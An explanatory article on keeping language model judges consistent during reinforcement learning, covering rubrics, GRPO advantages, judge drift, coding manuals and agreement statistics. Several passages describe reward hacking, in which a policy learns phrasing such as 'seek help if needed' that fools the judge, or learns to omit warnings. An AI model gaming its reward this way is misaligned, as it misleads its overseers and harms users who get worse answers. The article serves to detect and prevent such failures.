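# Keeping language model judges consistent through long reinforcement learning runs

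## Language models as scorers in reinforcement learning

With reinforcement learning, AI developers train a language model by scoring its answers. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and its parameters determine how probable each next token is. During training, the model answers the same prompt several times, a scorer rates the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers like the higher-rated ones more probable. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the score it receives is the *reward*.

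For some prompts, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the policy's final number with the known solution or by running the policy's code against a set of tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers depend on ground-truth answers, which many domains lack. No simple program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is complete, or whether a cover letter suits the job. Developers often use a second language model, the *judge*, to score such answers. Here, "judge" includes the model, its prompt, its criteria, its sampling settings and the software that runs it, because a change in any of them can change a score.

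A training run may need millions of scores, and the algorithm cannot distinguish sound scores from faulty ones. It therefore matters whether the judge applies the same standard throughout the run, and what the policy learns if the standard changes. Researchers who study human behaviour faced a similar problem with human scorers decades ago, and some of their methods also apply to language model judges.

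### From a prompt to an update

A developer can ask the judge for one overall mark or use a *rubric*, which breaks that mark into written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. If a user asks about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, an atomic rubric might have one criterion that the answer mentions that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and another that it suggests talking to a pharmacist. A *verdict* is one decision by the judge, on either a single criterion or a whole answer.

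Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built a full training loop on such rubrics for questions in medicine and science. A strong language model first wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini scored them as judge, and the training algorithm updated the policy. In the version that scores each criterion separately, the reward for an answer $\hat{y}$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted share of the criteria it meets:

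$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ met and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. They gave a pitfall, such as spreading misinformation, a weight of 0.9 and worded the criterion positively ("avoids misinformation") so that avoiding the pitfall adds to the score. A rubric with four essential criteria, three important, two optional and one pitfall has a total weight of 7.6, so an answer that fails one important and one optional criterion earns 6.6/7.6, or 0.87.

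"Rubrics as Rewards" also tested a judge that read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is arguably the cleaner evidence, since gpt-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers. However, the weighted sum has an advantage for consistency that neither benchmark measures, because it records a separate verdict on each criterion, which a person can check later.

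The next step turns rewards into an update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the answers to one prompt with each other. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight.

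| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.63 |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.82 |
| C | 8 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.82 |
| D | 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.82 |
| G | 6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.82 |
| H | 5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.63 |

The mean is 0.7. The squared differences from it add up to 0.12, so the variance is 0.12/8 = 0.015 and the standard deviation is 0.122. GRPO then makes the tokens of answer A more probable and those of H less probable, with twice the strength it applies to B or G. It makes no such adjustment for D or E. To keep the update small, the algorithm clips the incentive to change a token's probability by a large amount at once, and it penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model.

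Only differences within the group affect the advantages, so a judge that took 0.1 off all eight answers would leave the last column unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. If seven answers score 0.7 and one scores 0.8, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.033 and the 0.8 answer gets an advantage of +2.65, well above A's, because of a single criterion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that prompts on which the answers hardly differ receive larger advantages as a side effect. The variant of GRPO in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, subtracts the mean but skips the division, which would give the 0.8 answer an advantage of 0.09 and answer A 0.2.

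### A run of five million verdicts

An invented run will serve as the standing example. It has 1,000 updates, each update uses 64 prompts, the policy writes 8 answers to each prompt, and the judge applies 10 criteria to each answer:

$$1{,}000 \times 64 \times 8 \times 10 = 5{,}120{,}000 \text{ verdicts}$$

Each update uses 512 answers and 5,120 verdicts. One call to the judge can return several verdicts. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives prompts for judging a single criterion per call and for requesting all the verdicts on an answer at once. The example run would need 5.12 million calls the first way and 512,000 the second.

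Published runs are set up similarly, though some are smaller. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run with groups of eight answers, batches of 32 prompts and an average of 7.44 expert-written yes-or-no criteria, with a Gemini 3 Flash model as judge. The judge gave about 95,000 verdicts over roughly fifty updates. The average rubric score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. Because the judge produced these scores, they don't show by themselves whether the policy improved or the judge became more lenient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a much longer run, with thousands of reinforcement learning steps. It used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, it used a "generative reward model", a language model judge that applied a separate rubric to each prompt.

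Surveys suggest that this practice has spread quickly. According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics served mainly to evaluate finished models until 2023 and began to guide training over the following two years. By mid-2026 they could cite rubric-based reinforcement learning for medical consultation, emotional support, research planning and agents that write long research reports. They also cite one line of work that applied expert-written criteria to models from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates a selection of 19 methods. Nine train with GRPO or an extension of it, and a few only train a reward model. Counts of published methods reveal little about what share of commercial training runs use a judge, and the developers' own reports are better evidence. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further than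 its predecessor. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models, which learn from human annotations to output a single number, with rubric-guided data and a generative judge.

### Telling a changed judge from changed answers

Three terms distinguish the ways a judge's scores can go wrong. *Reliability* is how closely scores agree when the same judge, or another rater, scores the same answers again. *Validity* is how well the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. A judge that passed every answer over 300 words and failed the rest would be perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of medical accuracy. *Severity* is a judge's tendency to score low or high regardless of the answer. Two judges can rank eight answers identically even if one scores every answer 0.2 lower than the other.

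Checking a judge's validity requires a standard from outside the judge. One such standard is a *gold label*, a trusted score that comes from experts or from a known correct answer.

*Judge drift* is a change over time in the score a judge gives to the same answer. *Input shift* is a change over time in the answers themselves, which can raise or lower the judge's error rate even when the judge hasn't changed. The two are easy to confuse because they can look the same on a training chart.

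In a hypothetical run, a judge checks whether each answer tells the reader when to see a doctor. At update 100, it passes 60 out of 100 answers, and experts who read the same answers agree with it. At update 600, it passes 75 out of 100 new answers. The pass rate could have risen for three different reasons. To find out which one applies, the developer has the judge score the 100 old answers again and asks the experts to assess the new ones.

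| What happened | Old answers, rescored by the judge | New answers, judge | New answers, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge drift: the judge has become lenient | 75 pass | 75 pass | 60 pass |
| Input shift: the new answers mislead the judge | 60 pass | 75 pass | 60 pass |
| Input shift: the new answers are better | 60 pass | 75 pass | 75 pass |

In the middle case, the policy may have picked up the habit of closing with "seek help if needed", which the judge accepts and the experts find too vague to count. Gaining reward through the judge's errors, without improving the answers, is called *reward hacking*. The last case is the goal of training. Real runs can mix all three. Totals can mislead, because the number of passes might stay at 60 while ten verdicts flip from yes to no and ten flip from no to yes, so developers have to compare verdicts answer by answer. For this purpose, those who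 plan ahead keep an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers with frozen gold labels that the judge rescores at intervals.

*DeepSeekMath* had already raised the problem of input shift, warning that an old reward model may not be enough to supervise the policy as training progresses. It explored an iterative version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of historical data. Liu and colleagues find more broadly that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, do worse when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format differs from their training data.

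### Human observers and language model judges

In observational research, the scorers are people. A psychologist studying how doctors respond to distressed patients might film several hundred consultations, write a manual that says what counts as an empathic response, and train a handful of assistants to mark each one. In *Guidelines for reporting research using Systematic Coding of Observed human Behaviour (SCOBe)*, Hillen et al. call such a manual a codebook, which contains instructions for coding, the list of codes, and examples of how to apply them. They define coder drift as a change over time in how coders apply the codes. Researchers look for drift by checking, well after training, whether the coders still apply the manual as they did at the start.

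Coder drift is harder to catch when coders adjust their interpretations to agree with one another, which Hillen et al. call consensual coder drift. For example, two assistants who share an office may both come to count a polite nod as empathy. Their agreement stays high, or even improves, while both move away from the manual, so only a comparison with an outside standard would expose the drift.

Much of this also applies to a language model judge. The rubric and the judge's prompt correspond to the codebook, the policy's answers to the recordings, and the verdicts to the coded data. In both settings, someone has written down what to look for and then delegated far more decisions than anyone will review. Ambiguous wording causes problems in both, and so does assuming that a scorer who passed a test at the start will keep to the same standard.

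In some respects, a language model judge is easier to study than a human coder. It doesn't tire during an afternoon of scoring. A human who codes the same clip twice may be influenced by memory of the first code, which makes the coder seem more consistent than they are. A judge that starts every call from a blank context has no such memory, so a developer can have it score one answer a hundred times to measure how much its scores vary. If the judge reads several answers in one context, though, one answer can influence the score of another.

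A language model judge can also change all at once. Human drift tends to be gradual and differs from coder to coder, but an operator can replace the judge model between two updates of the same run. The new model then gives every later verdict, and no scorer still applies the old standard. In some designs, the judge changes as part of training. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy acts as its own judge, and reinforcement learning trains its judging together with its answering. DeepSeek presents this as a source of robust scoring, and a judge that reasons better may well score better, but the standard at the end of the run comes from a different model than the standard at the start. Shan and Shao warn of a related risk, that feedback loops and drifting criteria can arise when rubrics and policy evolve together.

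The comparison fails most seriously because the judge's scores change the policy, whereas the assistant's codes don't change the doctors in the films. The policy produces 512,000 answers in the example run, and each update makes whatever the judge rewarded more common, including what it rewarded by mistake. If a human coder tends to mistake politeness for empathy, the study loses some accuracy, and how much depends on how polite the doctors happened to be. If a judge has the same tendency, polite answers become more common as the run goes on, because its scores train the policy to write them.

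## Writing scoring instructions that a judge can apply consistently

If a criterion reads only "shows empathy", a judge that mistakes politeness for empathy may still be following its instructions. Observational researchers try to define what counts as meeting a criterion in the coding manual before anyone codes the main recordings, and a developer can do the same for a rubric before training starts.

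### From coding manual to rubric

A manual first defines the unit, the stretch of behaviour that receives one code. In the filmed consultations, that could be a whole visit, one turn of speech or ten seconds of film. Two assistants with the same idea of empathy will report different totals if one codes by turn and the other by visit. For a judge, the unit is usually one criterion applied to one answer, but the developer must still decide whether "the answer" includes earlier turns of the conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, told their judge to score only the last reply.

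The next step is to write an operational definition, which ties each code to something a coder can see. Datavyu's *Draft a Coding Manual*, a guide for users of a video-coding program, contrasts the bare label "object touch" with a usable definition, in which the child touches a detached object small enough to hold, with at least one finger, for at least half a second. *The nature and structure of maternal parenting practices and infant behaviors* required every definition to refer to directly observable behaviour, to be unambiguous, and to need little or no inference. Datavyu also advises writing for a stranger, because the criteria are unfamiliar to new coders and, a few years later, to the people who wrote them. A judge that starts each call from a blank context is always in the position of a new coder, so whatever the team agreed in a meeting about the meaning of "empathy" has no effect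 unless someone writes it into the prompt.

Examples and non-examples show what a definition covers, and decision rules settle the cases that are still unclear. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a judge prompt with several such rules. If a criterion has more than one part, the answer must meet every part. Items listed after "such as" are only illustrations, so an answer that warns of cramps from iron tablets meets a criterion about stomach side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". If a criterion describes a fault, the judge marks only whether the fault is present, and the criterion's negative weight lowers the reward if it is.

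Researchers who write a coding manual then pilot it. For *Addressing fears of children with Williams syndrome*, the first author and a graduate student separately coded a therapy video from outside the sample, expecting to revise the scheme afterwards. To count the coding as reliable, the study required 80% agreement and a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of at least 0.70. To pilot a rubric, two people and the judge can separately score a few dozen answers to prompts that the run won't use. Both people are necessary because if they disagree with each other, the wording is probably at fault. If they agree but the judge scores differently, a clearer sentence may help, but the judge may also be too weak for the criterion.

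Revising scoring instructions can improve agreement, though researchers seldom isolate its effect. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* reports kappas for three versions of a coding scheme. With the second version, kappas for interactions with animals and objects were as low as 0.16 in one study. With the third, agreement was moderate to excellent in every category. The coders and samples also changed, so the revision may not explain all of the improvement.

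Once the pilot is good enough, the manual's writers freeze it for the main coding. Datavyu calls a manual a "living document" and recommends recording who made each change and when. For a training run, the equivalent is freezing the exact text of the rubric and the judge's prompt under a version number.

### One criterion, rewritten

Suppose a developer drafts the criterion "Explains the risks clearly" for the question about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, and two pharmacists test it on five answers and disagree about all five.

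| Warning in the answer | Why the pharmacists disagree | Change that removes the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen can push your blood pressure up." | One expects the kidneys to come up as well | Separate criteria for blood pressure and kidneys |
| "NSAIDs may attenuate antihypertensives and precipitate renal impairment." | One marks accuracy, the other objects to the jargon | A separate criterion for plain words |
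| "Ibuprofen can affect your blood pressure." | One finds the meaning obvious, the other wants a direction | Borderline rule: the answer must name the harm |
| "Have your doctor keep an eye on your kidneys." | One infers a danger, the other sees only advice | Non-example: advice to have a check-up does not count |
| "There's a small chance it raises your blood pressure and strains your kidneys." | One thinks "a small chance" undoes the warning | Example: a hedged warning counts |

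The rewritten version has three criteria:

1. The answer states that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or make blood-pressure tablets work less well.
2. The answer states that ibuprofen taken with some blood-pressure tablets can harm the kidneys.
3. The answer puts these risks in everyday words, or explains any medical term it uses for them. If it names neither risk, mark this criterion as not met.

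The last sentence prevents an answer that gives no warning at all from earning the point for plain words just because it contains no unexplained jargon. A human coder might notice that awarding the point makes no sense and ask about it, but a judge might pass such answers thousands of times, and the policy would learn to omit warnings.

Splitting a criterion also changes the reward. In a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, the original criterion on risks counted for 10% of the score. Replacing it with three criteria of full weight would bring the total to twelve and raise the share for risks to 25%. To keep the old balance, a developer has to give each new criterion a third of the old weight. The split would also increase the number of verdicts in the example run from 5.1 million to 6.1 million.

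The pharmacists can now agree on all five answers and still measure too little. An answer could recommend ibuprofen for four paragraphs, then meet all three criteria in its final line. Checkable wording improves reliability by leaving out whatever is hard to check, which may include some of what the author cared about.

### How much the wording matters

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) measured how removing parts of a judge's instructions affects its agreement with human ratings. GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5, using a prompt that contained a reference answer and a description of each score. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings. The correlation fell to 0.64 without the reference answer, to 0.59 without the score descriptions, and to 0.49 without either. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, the correlation fell further, from 0.64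 to 0.35.

Removing both parts of the prompt hardly changed GPT-4o's repeatability. Over five repeated ratings, its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scoring, was 0.91 with the full prompt and 0.90 without both parts. A developer who tested this judge only by rerunning it would have seen almost no difference between good and poor instructions.

Describing only the top and bottom scores worked about as well as describing all five. Asking the judge to reason before scoring made little difference when the instructions were complete, but when the score descriptions were removed, alpha was 0.91 with reasoning and 0.82 without it. The average of five sampled ratings tracked human ratings slightly better than a single deterministic rating did (0.67 against 0.64), but it required five times as many ratings.

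Developers can also automate part of the rewriting. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with short stories that people had already rated using a codebook with entries as vague as "mostly complex with minor areas lacking depth". A reasoning model rated each story several times, and the researchers kept only the reasoning traces that ended in the human rating. A language model wrote step-by-step instructions from ten of these traces per score level and extracted short critiques from another fifty per level. The researchers grouped similar critiques and used the most typical ones to add detail to the description of each score. The new codebook includes instructions such as checking whether characters, plot and setting are developed and connected. Language model raters using it agreed more closely with the human ratings and with one another. However, a model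 can reach the same rating as a person for different reasons, so the new codebook is better evidence of what predicts the ratings than of what the raters were thinking. It also still contains vague phrases like "some complexity".

All of this assumes that the judge applies the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations without changing the answers. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict each time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of pairs and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and a manual check may have missed some bad ones, but faulty reversals would have to be very common to explain such low rates. Reversing a few criteria in a pilot takes little extra work. If the verdicts don't change, the judge is probably scoring its general impression of the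 answer, and better definitions won't help much.

### The form of the verdict

After settling the criteria, the developer has to choose how the judge reports its decision. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared the common options in training. In their reference protocol, the judge receives one criterion per call and writes a critique, then a true-or-false verdict. They changed one feature at a time by replacing the verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, removing the critique, moving the critique after the verdict, or putting all criteria in one call.

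They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on the medical and scientific questions from Gunjal and colleagues, sampling eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each policy on two medical and two scientific test sets. The table gives the average of the four test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

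| Protocol | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 3B judge | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20B judge | Qwen3-1.7B, 3B judge | Qwen3-1.7B, 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: critique, then true/false | 0.270 | 0.289 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.282 | 0.300 | 0.407 | 0.426 |
| Verdict only | 0.286 | 0.285 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| Verdict, then critique | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| All criteria in one call | 0.255 | 0.281 | 0.403 | 0.416 |

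To assess the judgments, the researchers took gold labels from three stronger models, using the majority vote for true-or-false verdicts and the average for ratings. They measured stability in two ways. Repeated-call agreement compares each pair among five verdicts on the same answer and criterion. Decision-rule robustness is the share of verdicts that stay the same under the normal prompt, a conservative rule that counts only what is directly observable in the answer, and a permissive rule that counts what the answer reasonably supports. If verdicts on a criterion change with the rule, that criterion needs its own rule for borderline cases.

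The 20B judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations of policy and subject, yet training on them produced the better policy in seven of eight test comparisons. Zhang, Li and colleagues point to ties as the explanation. A group whose eight answers all earn the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. If two answers each partly meet a criterion, a true-or-false judge may fail both, while a rating judge can give one a 3 and the other a 6. Even if both ratings are somewhat off, they can still rank the better answer higher. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

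Ties can't be the whole explanation, though. When the 20B judge gave verdicts without critiques on Qwen3-1.7B's answers to medical questions, 69% of answer pairs tied during the first 80 steps of one run, against 35% under the reference protocol. The finished policies still scored almost the same on both medical tests (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321).

Ratings also scored as more stable in seven of eight combinations, but the measure can make a judge look much steadier with ratings even when it wavers equally often in both formats. Four "true" verdicts and one "false" give an agreement of 0.60, because four of the ten pairs disagree. Four ratings of 6 and one of 7 give 0.96, because a one-point gap counts as only a tenth of a disagreement.

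Putting the critique after the verdict gave the best score, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. It helped most with the 3B judge, perhaps because a weak judge that writes a mistaken critique first then gives a verdict to match. This order also made the judge more lenient, so it recognized more of the criteria that answers met but fewer of those they missed. Verdicts without critiques were the most repeatable, but they trained the best policy in only three comparisons. A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so the advantage over verdicts alone must come from the changed prompt or from chance.

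Sending all the criteria in one call saves money but reduces quality somewhat. It lowered accuracy and agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight combinations, and won only six of 16 policy comparisons. The 3B judge passed more criteria at every position in the list, especially early and in the middle, while the 20B judge changed much less. A shared call also lets one verdict influence the next, which is a form of halo effect.

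Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and the 16 comparisons are not independent, because each trained policy was evaluated on two tests. GPT-OSS-120B, which supplied some of the gold labels, is also from the same family as the 20B judge, so any preference the two models share would be mistaken for quality. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, ratings won three of four tests, as did the later critique, and using one call for everything split the tests evenly. The evidence for using separate calls with a weak judge is fairly good. For the other choices, a developer would do better to compare protocols in short training runs than to pick the one with the highest accuracy.

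### When the authors change their minds

A pilot finds wording that people read differently, but it helps less when the people writing the instructions don't yet know what they want. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted names of people and things from tweets. As they graded outputs, five wanted to add criteria for faults they hadn't foreseen and also reinterpreted their existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

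Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. The study was small and its sessions were short, so the participants' criteria might have stopped changing with more time. The researchers doubted it, because the criteria were adapting to the outputs, and new outputs keep coming. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building scoring rules from examples, adds that the rules have to account for every input and that they grow more complex as the inputs become more diverse.

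The best argument for revising a rubric during a run is that reinforcement learning is designed to produce new kinds of output. The rubric's writers drafted it after reading answers from an untrained policy. If they discover at update 600 of the example run that "seek help if needed" satisfies a criterion it shouldn't, a judge using a frozen rubric will keep rewarding the phrase wherever it appears in the remaining 204,800 answers. Teachers who find an unforeseen error halfway through a pile of essays amend the marking scheme and regrade the earlier ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite several training methods in which the rubrics change along with the policy.

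The proper-noun example also shows a danger, because the two participants relaxed their standard to fit what the model produced. If this happened in a training run, the policy's habits would shape the rubric, the rubric would then reward those habits, and there would be no fixed standard for measuring how far both had moved.

Some apparent improvements in a standard may also be noise. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two ratings was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, and one person's rating had to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 to be distinguishable from ordinary variation. The average rose by 0.44 points. The team also tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to pick new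 ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier picks, but the gain disappeared after correction for the rise in the repeated idea. Neither that rise nor the corrected difference was distinguishable from zero, so the title's "drifts" overstates the results. The weight that the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity showed no significant change. These findings favour keeping the criteria and their weights fixed during a run, and distrusting revisions based on one person's second thoughts.

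Scores from before and after a rubric revision are also not comparable. *Who Drifted* (2026) creates a case of judge drift by changing only the prompt. The model and the 0-to-4 scale stay the same, but the new instructions are stricter and tell the judge to choose the lower score when unsure between two. An unannounced edit to a rubric has the same effect. Gold labels made under the old rubric may be wrong under the new one, and the edited rubric trains the policy towards different answers.

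A team can keep most of the benefit of revising its rubric by making revisions rare and visible. It freezes the rubric, logs hard cases, and considers revisions only at planned checkpoints. Before adopting a new version, the team has the judge score the anchor set under both versions and asks experts to relabel the answers that the change affects. An edit meant only to clarify should not change the verdicts on clear cases. If many of them flip, the team has changed its standard. With 500 anchor answers and ten criteria, scoring both versions takes 10,000 verdicts, about 0.2% of the example run.

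## Measuring a judge's reliability before training

Once the rubric is frozen, a developer can test how consistently the judge applies it before training begins. The test needs a few hundred answers from the untrained policy, more than one score for each answer, and gold labels for as many answers as the experts have time to read. Comparing the judge's first and second scores shows how repeatable they are. Comparing two judges shows how much the scores depend on the choice of model, and comparing the judge with the gold labels shows how accurate it is. All three comparisons use the same few coefficients, so "agreement was 0.8" could, by itself, refer to any of them.

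### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of answers on which two sets of verdicts match. It is easy to understand, but it looks high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use the same label 95% of the time. If both assigned labels at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance.

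*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement expected by chance. Suppose a judge and an expert decide whether each of 100 answers tells the reader when to see a doctor.

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge: not met | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, so the observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.85. If the two decided independently but kept their own pass rates, they would both say "met" on 0.70 × 0.65 of the answers and both say "not met" on 0.30 × 0.35, which makes the chance agreement $p_e$ equal to 0.56. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

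$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} = 0.66$$

A judge that passed every answer would agree with this expert 65% of the time and have a kappa of zero.

Plain kappa handles two raters and treats all disagreements alike. *Krippendorff's alpha* handles any number of raters, copes with missing scores, and lets the developer decide how much each kind of disagreement counts:

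$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, every mismatch counts equally. For numerical ratings, disagreement is usually measured as the squared difference, so a 6 against a 9 counts nine times as much as a 6 against a 7.

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, suits numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the scoring. Its two common versions treat a harsher judge differently. If a second judge scores every answer exactly one point lower than the first, the consistency version stays at 1, while the absolute-agreement version falls. The consistency version suits GRPO, because subtracting a constant from every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Absolute agreement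 matters for a progress chart, where the same deduction would make the policy look worse.

| Measure | Suitable data | What it tells the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any verdicts | How often two sets of verdicts match |
| Cohen's kappa | Two sets of unordered labels, such as yes and no | How far they match beyond chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, gaps allowed | The same, with small disagreements counting less if the scale has an order |
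| Intraclass correlation | Numerical ratings | How much of the variation in scores comes from the answers |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, points out that kappa with quadratic weights, which penalizes each disagreement by the squared distance between the two ratings, estimates the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

### How better answers can lower kappa

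Kappa depends on the answers being judged as well as on the judge, so it is risky here to rely on a fixed threshold such as 0.8, which researchers often treat as good agreement.

For example, a judge might accept 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. A developer tests it on 2,000 answers early in training, when half are good, and on another 2,000 later, when 95% are good.

| | Half the answers good | 95% of the answers good |
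|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 950 of 1,000 | 1,805 of 1,900 |
| Bad answers accepted | 100 of 1,000 | 10 of 100 |
| Agreement with gold labels | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.61 |

The judge hasn't changed, and its percent agreement has risen slightly. Kappa fell because nearly all the answers are now good, so chance would produce most of the agreement. If training raised the share of good answers to 99%, kappa would drop to 0.25. A successful run therefore tends to push kappa down, and a developer who mistook the drop for judge drift could stop a run that was going well.

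The lower kappa reflects a real change: the judge has become less useful for sorting the policy's answers, though it is no less accurate on either good or bad ones. In the early test, 50 of its 950 rejections were good answers. In the later one, 95 of 185 were, which is more than half. A developer can distinguish this change from a loss of accuracy by recording the acceptance rates for good and bad answers separately. Those rates don't depend on the mix of good and bad answers, although they can still change if the bad answers become harder to recognize.

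### Splitting the variation into its sources

A single coefficient also hides where the inconsistency comes from. *Generalizability theory*, which psychologists developed for tests that people score, divides the variation in scores among its sources. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to essays by 30 writers, with two human raters and seven AI raters. Its sources of variation are the writers, the writing tasks and the raters, along with their combinations. For a training judge, the corresponding sources are answers ($a$), judges ($j$) and occasions ($o$):

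$$\sigma^2(X) = \sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_o + \sigma^2_{aj} + \sigma^2_{ao} + \sigma^2_{jo} + \sigma^2_{ajo,e}$$

The first term, $\sigma^2_a$, is the variation between answers that is common to all judges, which is what the developer wants to measure. Differences in severity between judges go into $\sigma^2_j$, and a shift that affects every judge on one occasion goes into $\sigma^2_o$. The term $\sigma^2_{aj}$ covers an individual judge's preferences, such as favoring answers with headings. If one judge becomes stricter on all answers between March and April, the change adds to $\sigma^2_{jo}$, so uniform drift in one judge has its own component. The term $\sigma^2_{ao}$ would require a change in all judges' scores of one answer on one occasion, which is unlikely when the judges are separate models. The last term contains all other variation, including random variation from call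 to call.

To estimate these components, the developer has every judge score every answer on every occasion. With only one call for each combination, the developer can't separate noise from a change in how a judge treats certain answers, so the last term includes both. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks, where noise can't be measured from a single run.

The estimates then allow a projection, called a *decision study*, of how reliable an average score would be under a different design. For comparisons between answers, where severity cancels out, the reliability with $n_j$ judges and $n_o$ occasions is

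$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{aj}}{n_j} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ao}}{n_o} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ajo,e}}{n_j n_o}}$$

Suppose a pilot finds $\sigma^2_a$ = 0.60, $\sigma^2_{aj}$ = 0.25, $\sigma^2_{ao}$ = 0 and $\sigma^2_{ajo,e}$ = 0.15.

| Design | Projected reliability |
|---|---|
| One judge, one score | 0.60 |
| One judge, average of five scores | 0.68 |
| One judge, average of unlimited scores | 0.71 |
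| Five judges, one score each | 0.88 |

Averaging repeated calls removes only the noise. The judge's preferences remain in the average no matter how many times it scores the answer, so the last two designs differ far more than the first two.

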